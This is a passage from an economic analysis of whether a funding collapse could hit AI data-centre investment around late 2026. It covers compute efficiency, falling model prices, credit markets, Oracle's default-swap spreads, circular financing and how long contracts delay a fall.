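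Better algorithms therefore depend on computing power, even though they also substitute for it. Researchers find them by testing many ideas, most of which fail. This helps explain Kaplan's remark in the same article that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Some improvements also become substantial only in large models. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that saves about 10% of the computing power in a small training run but three-quarters in a run 100,000 times larger. A company that stopped building larger models would never discover how good such a design is.

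These reasons for a developer to keep spending are weaker reasons for an investor to expect a profit. A rival can copy an algorithm, unlike a data centre, by hiring someone who knows it or reading a paper. It can then train a similar model for a few hundred million dollars without paying for the failed experiments. The more progress depends on ideas, the more easily cheaper competitors can follow, including the Chinese developers of open-weight models that Marcus described.

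Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks that people exaggerate this threat, because the leading developers' models are also becoming cheaper to run. His argument explains how these developers can match a rival's price, but not how they would recover the cost of the research.

More efficient models can reduce or increase demand for data centres, depending on how much more customers use them. If a model needs a tenth of the computing power, demand for chips halves if customers use it five times as much and doubles if they use it 20 times as much. The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI more than tripled in eight months of 2026 while the price of any given ability was falling steeply, so use must have grown faster than prices fell. But many companies were adopting coding agents for the first time during those months. If efficiency keeps improving at this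 rate after that burst of adoption ends, the industry could have more chips than it needs.

### Better models and higher revenue

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a fixed score with AI has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Electricity, batteries and DNA sequencing never became cheaper so quickly. Tabarrok gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which answered 75% of a set of difficult science questions correctly in January 2025 at about $0.30 a question. By the middle of 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question.

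If competition pushes prices down as fast as costs, a developer that stops improving its model has to sell 13 times as much after a year to earn the same revenue. This qualifies Ng and Fenollosa's argument that today's models would support businesses even if progress ended, because the models' developers would soon be selling something very cheap. If every developer stopped at once, prices would eventually settle near the cost of running the models.

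Developers therefore need progress to keep their prices up, but progress does not guarantee higher revenue. OpenAI's revenue was flat this autumn even though it had released a stronger model. Customers may be satisfied with the old model, prefer a rival's, or be unable to use the new ability because some other step in their work takes just as long. Time horizons and test scores measure how much AI can do, so they don't show who will pay for it.

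The kind of improvement matters too, because most other work is harder to check than programming. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a few harder-to-check tasks in METR's latest update. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and called for much more work on measuring their performance on them.

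Two or three tasks are a small sample, and models have quickly overtaken people on other tests that once looked hard. But if the weakness persists, models could keep doubling their time horizons on programming tasks while lawyers, managers and designers still pay for little more than a chatbot. Revenue would then be too low to support the current rate of building, even though the measurements investors watch most closely showed no slowdown.

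## What credit and share markets show about the risk to funding

Disappointing revenue reduces investment only if it leads lenders to refuse a loan, shareholders to refuse to buy new shares, or a company to cancel an order. In the second half of 2026, lenders began to demand better terms from AI companies, and several of those companies' shares fell sharply. Nvidia still expected its sales to rise in the following quarter.

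### From disappointing revenue to a funding collapse

Funding could collapse while people keep using AI in the following way.

1. AI companies' revenue grows, but by less than investors expected.
2. Lenders charge more or stop lending, and shareholders will no longer pay the old price for new shares.
3. Companies that relied on this money cancel or postpone orders for chips and data centres.
4. The suppliers of those chips and data centres lose revenue. Some of them have borrowed against it and cannot repay.
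5. Lenders who lose money on the suppliers become more cautious about the whole industry, which leads back to step 2.

Unlike in the accelerator effect, customers may all stay and still want more capacity, but the companies that would build it cannot raise the money.

Suppose a company earns 50 a year from its customers and spends 30 on serving them. It invests the remaining 20 plus 75 from lenders and shareholders, for a total of 95. The next year, lenders and shareholders provide only 25. The year after that, they provide 15, after losing money on the company's suppliers.

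| | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Cost of serving customers | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Outside money | 75 | 25 | 15 |
| Investment | 95 | 45 | 35 |
| Fall since the first year | | 53% | 63% |

The percentage fall in investment equals the share that comes from outside multiplied by the fraction of outside money that disappears. In the second year, that is 79% times 67%, or 53%. If a company pays for more than half of its investment itself, outsiders cannot halve that investment even by withdrawing completely. Growing revenue can also reduce the fall. If the company's own money had risen from 20 to 40 in the second year, it would have invested 65, a fall of 32%.

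The process can also start at the second step, without any disappointment about AI. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million, and the tenant's rent leaves the owner $12 million a year after running costs, whatever the interest rate. The owner borrows $80 million and puts in $20 million. At 8% interest, the owner pays the lenders $6.4 million a year and keeps $5.6 million, a 28% return on the $20 million. At 11% the return drops to 16%, and at 14% to 4%, which is too little to justify the risk of building.

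Interest rates were already high by late 2026. The US government was paying 5.02% to borrow for ten years on 4 December, and investors expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise its main rate the following week, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

### The Bank of England's warning

On 26 November 2026 the Bank of England warned that AI companies' borrowing was making the world's financial system more fragile. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says AI investment has supported economic growth, but describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank thinks trouble in one market is now more likely to spread to others.

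Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expected the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. That is about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, which credit rating agencies consider fairly safe. The industry, including chip makers and data centre operators, was borrowing more than the British government, and the Bank expected it to need still more in 2027. The Bank also thought that borrowing on this scale might be pushing up interest rates around the world, which would make AI companies' own future loans more expensive.

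The Bank of England put the hyperscalers' total debts and commitments at just over $4 trillion. This includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup loans as well as ordinary debt (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026). In *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, Faisal (2026) names the six companies as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX, and stresses that the total is not a loss. The total is nearly six times what the companies planned to spend on equipment and buildings in 2026. The Bank is concerned that these commitments would be harder to meet if people came to expect less revenue from AI.

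Some of the commitments do not count as debt in the hyperscalers' own accounts. A separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, borrows the money to build a data centre. A hyperscaler then leases the building, and the rent repays the loan. The hyperscaler may also guarantee some of the debt. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the hyperscaler would have to pay if the project failed.

*AI's financial Jenga towers start to wobble* (Hoffman, 2026) describes arrangements that also include insurance policies and payments that fall due when a project reaches a certain stage. If one part fails, lenders and insurers can lose money. An Oracle project in New Mexico came close to this. Its electricity supply was late, and Oracle told the developer that the delay excused it from some of its obligations, or at least postponed them. According to 董's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, a Chinese account of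 reporting by The Information, people familiar with the project's $18 billion loan thought Oracle would still owe the rent even if the power never came. Even so, the loan was trading at about 90 cents on the dollar by November, according to *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026), so the late power connection meant a loss of about a tenth for any lender who sold at that price.

The Bank watches for threats to the financial system, which can differ from threats to AI funding. If hedge funds lost money on AI shares, they might have to sell government bonds to repay their loans. That would hurt the bond market even if data centre building continued. The Bank found that recent swings in AI share prices had done only limited damage to other markets.

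### Circular financing

Financing is circular when a supplier gives money to a customer who uses it to buy the supplier's products. In November 2025 Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced a deal of this kind. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, which would use Nvidia's chips to provide it. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion.

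If Microsoft and Nvidia both invested the full amount, their $15 billion could pay for half of Anthropic's purchases. Microsoft would record $30 billion of sales and Nvidia would sell more chips, but only half of the $30 billion would have come from anyone else. Treating the whole sum as evidence of demand for AI would therefore count the suppliers' own investment as demand.

Anthropic received real computing capacity from the deal, and its revenue has since grown so much that money from customers can now pay far more of the bill. Suppliers in other industries also help their customers buy. In the late 1990s, makers of telephone equipment lent money to new network operators, many of which later failed.

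Such deals make a downturn worse because the suppliers lose sales and investment value at the same time. If Anthropic's customers left, Microsoft would lose a tenant for its data centres, and its stake in Anthropic would lose value. Nvidia would sell fewer chips and lose money on its stake. Both companies would then have less to invest in their other customers, who would buy less in turn. Circular financing therefore speeds up the last two steps of a collapse, though it also speeds up growth while outside customers are spending more each year.

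### What lenders were charging

From the summer of 2026, companies with weaker credit ratings had to offer lenders better terms. 董 reports that all four high-yield data centre bonds issued since July sold for less than their face value, compared with three of the ten before them. High-yield, or "junk", bonds pay more interest because the borrower is more likely to default. One of the four came from CleanSpark, a bitcoin mining company building a data centre for Meta. It sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar, with interest of 7.875%. The discount cost CleanSpark about $35 million, which is little for a deal of this size, but investors demanded it even though Meta, a very safe tenant, would be paying the rent.

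According to 董, three large banks that had helped to finance OpenAI's and Oracle's data centres had become more selective about projects, though no major deal had yet collapsed. Parekh (2026), in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*, reports that AI companies worldwide issued $113 billion of debt in June and only $23 billion in September, a fall of 80%. Two months' figures are a poor guide to the market, because a few giant deals can change the total. By November some smaller cloud companies had shelved planned bonds, according to The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a Reuters report. Parekh expects companies to finish the data centres, but more slowly.

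The change has hardly affected the hyperscalers. The extra interest investors wanted on hyperscaler bonds, relative to government debt, had risen by about 0.25 percentage points since the start of the year, compared with 0.04 points for investment-grade companies in general. On $305 billion of bonds, an extra 0.25 points comes to about $760 million a year, or roughly 0.1% of what these companies planned to spend.

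Oracle is the exception. It has borrowed heavily to build data centres for AI developers, and its operations no longer bring in enough cash to pay for them. In July the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's rating to one notch above junk, according to 赵, in *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*. In October, Dimauro (2026) reported in *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* that investors were buying credit default swaps, which insure against a default, on Oracle and on CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out AI chips. On 4 December the yearly cost of this insurance for Oracle reached a record 3.85% of the amount insured, according to 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换利差升至历史新高* (2026).

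The price of insurance against default implies a rough probability of default. On the usual assumption that lenders would recover 40% of their money, the chance of a default within five years is 1 − e^(−5s/0.6), where s is the yearly cost of the insurance as a fraction of the debt.

| Date | Yearly cost of insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|
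| November 2025 | Under $60,000 | Under 5% |
| July 2026 | $198,000 | 15% |
| 12 November 2026 | About $300,000 | 22% |
| 4 December 2026 | $385,000 | 27% |

The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of insurance want a reward for taking the risk. Some buyers may also use Oracle's debt as a convenient bet against AI in general. But neither effect easily explains such a large rise, which has already made borrowing expensive for Oracle and so begun the second step of the collapse there. Oracle's bonds due in 2031 were yielding 8.47%, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*.

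### The sell-off of 4 December 2026

AI shares fell sharply on Friday 4 December. Xinhua's closing figures for the main American indexes almost exactly match the preliminary ones Reuters gave in The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). The table adds figures from two Associated Press articles, *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) and *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026), and from 每日经济新闻's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026). The CoreWeave figure is from an hour before the market closed.

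| Company or index | Change on 4 December |
|---|---|
| CoreWeave | −12% |
| Nvidia | −7.8% |
| Oracle | −7.8% |
| SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI | −7% |
| Philadelphia index of chip companies | −6.4% |
| Kospi, South Korea's main index | −5% |
| Nasdaq Composite, which contains many technology companies | −2.4% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% |
| FTSE 100, London's main index | +0.5% |
| Anthropic | More than +4% |

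Several pieces of news came at about the same time. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was well below its internal target. Nvidia confirmed that its quarterly accounts would be late and that it had found serious weaknesses in its financial controls. The day before, senators had questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that had ended up in China. A weak jobs report raised doubts about the American economy, though it also made further interest rate rises less likely.

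The differences between companies suggest which news mattered. Nvidia's late accounts could explain its fall, but AMD, a rival that might have hoped to win some of Nvidia's customers, also fell by more than 8%. Investors were therefore worried about demand for AI chips in general. The heavy losses at Oracle and SoftBank fit the news about OpenAI, on which both depend. The jobs report is a less likely cause, since more companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell.

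Anthropic's rise suggests that investors were not giving up on AI. Its shares closed at a record high after rising for seven days in a row. Investors seem to have decided that more of the industry's revenue would go to Anthropic and less to OpenAI, and that OpenAI's suppliers would suffer. Early in the afternoon of the record close, Anthropic's shares had been down 1%, which shows how little can be inferred from prices during the day.

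A few days of falling prices can show which companies investors consider most exposed, but not whether anyone has cancelled an order. The losses may also not last. Friday's fall wiped out the S&P 500's earlier gain, leaving the index almost unchanged for the week. In one week of November, companies in the Nasdaq Composite had lost more than $4 trillion of market value, but recovered part of it within days.

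A lasting fall in share prices would matter more than a brief one because it would make raising money more expensive. Suppose a company worth $100 billion sells $10 billion of new shares, which gives the buyers 9% of the company. If its value has halved to $50 billion, the same sale gives them 17%, and the existing owners may decide to build less rather than give up that much. A company can put off a share sale for a week, but it can't always wait a year for prices to recover. This is a problem for OpenAI, which may soon try to list its shares and is still using up cash quickly.

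### What could hold investment up

The best reason to doubt that lenders could cause a funding winter is the hyperscalers' large profits from other businesses. According to 董, the hyperscalers expected to spend about $700 billion in 2026 and similar amounts for several years. If the $305 billion of bonds is all the outside money they use, they pay for the other $395 billion, or 56%, themselves. Their spending would then fall by 44% if they could sell no bonds, slightly less than a funding winter requires. An 80% drop in borrowing, like the one between June and September, would cut it by 35%.

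These figures are close enough to half to leave room for doubt. The $305 billion excludes bank loans and the money that special purpose vehicles borrow. If outside sources provided $400 billion of the $700 billion, losing all of it would cut spending by 57%. But the hyperscalers also borrow for other purposes, which would make the share of AI spending at risk smaller.

The calculation also assumes that the hyperscalers want to keep spending. Their cash flow protects them if lenders pull back, but they could still decide to spend less. If they concluded that new data centres would stand half empty, they could return the money to their shareholders, who might well prefer that. Part of their cash also comes from AI developers, and that part would shrink in a downturn, when they would need it.

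Signed orders are the second defence. Oracle had $664 billion of them in November, according to Dubitsky, a long-standing critic of the company's credit rating. He estimates that about 45% of that, or $299 billion, depends on OpenAI. Oracle has also signed about $300 billion of leases and purchase contracts that it cannot easily leave. If OpenAI paid only half of what it had promised, Oracle would lose about $150 billion of future revenue and still owe everything under its own contracts. Orders from a customer that relies on investors can support building only while those investors keep funding the customer. Orders from Anthropic are safer than those from OpenAI because Anthropic's revenue nearly covers its costs.

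Governments might also step in, since many regard AI as vital to their military and economic strength, but so far they have provided little of the money. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Together these are worth at most $800 million, about a thousandth of what the hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026. Governments would have to find $350 billion a year to replace half of that spending.

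Governments could guarantee loans more cheaply, but politicians may not want to. When OpenAI's finance chief suggested government guarantees for data centre loans in November 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, and OpenAI dropped the idea. Governments might be more generous in a crisis, especially if they feared falling behind a rival. But the Bank of England points out that rising public debt has left them less able to respond to shocks. A backlash against data centres in the American elections of November 2026 also made support for the industry less popular.

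### Whether contracts delay a fall or prevent it

Long contracts make the initial drop in investment smaller, but their effect after that depends on how long the trouble lasts. Suppose the industry invests 100 a year. Contracts with two years left require 60 of this, and companies can cancel the other 40. When money becomes scarce, they cut the 40 to 10. Once the contracts end, they sign new ones worth only 20.

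| Year | Under contract | Not under contract | Total investment | Fall from the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shortage | 60 | 40 | 100 | |
| 1 | 60 | 10 | 70 | 30% |
| 2 | 60 | 10 | 70 | 30% |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 70% |

The contracts prevent a funding winter if lenders recover their confidence during the second year, because companies then sign new contracts before the old ones end and investment never halves. If the shortage lasts three years, the contracts only delay the winter.

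Contracts can also make the later fall deeper. In the example, builders add 120 of contracted capacity during the first two years. If demand has stopped growing, that capacity stands idle, and companies have less reason to build in the third year than they would without the contracts.

The total value of a contract can also overstate how much building it supports. Much of the $900.9 billion that Anthropic has committed is rent for capacity that will already exist when the payment falls due. When Anthropic pays rent in 2040 on a building finished in 2028, the money repays the people who financed it, without requiring any new construction.

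Finally, a supplier may not enforce a contract in full. If OpenAI could not pay Oracle, Oracle could sue OpenAI and perhaps push it into bankruptcy, or accept smaller payments over a longer period. Suppliers often accept smaller payments because they recover more that way. Oracle would then cut its own construction to match, even though the original contract was still in force.

A funding winter would therefore be slow to appear in the investment figures. If lenders began to withdraw in 2027 and the contracts worked as in the example, annual investment would not fall by half until 2029, long after share prices had reacted.
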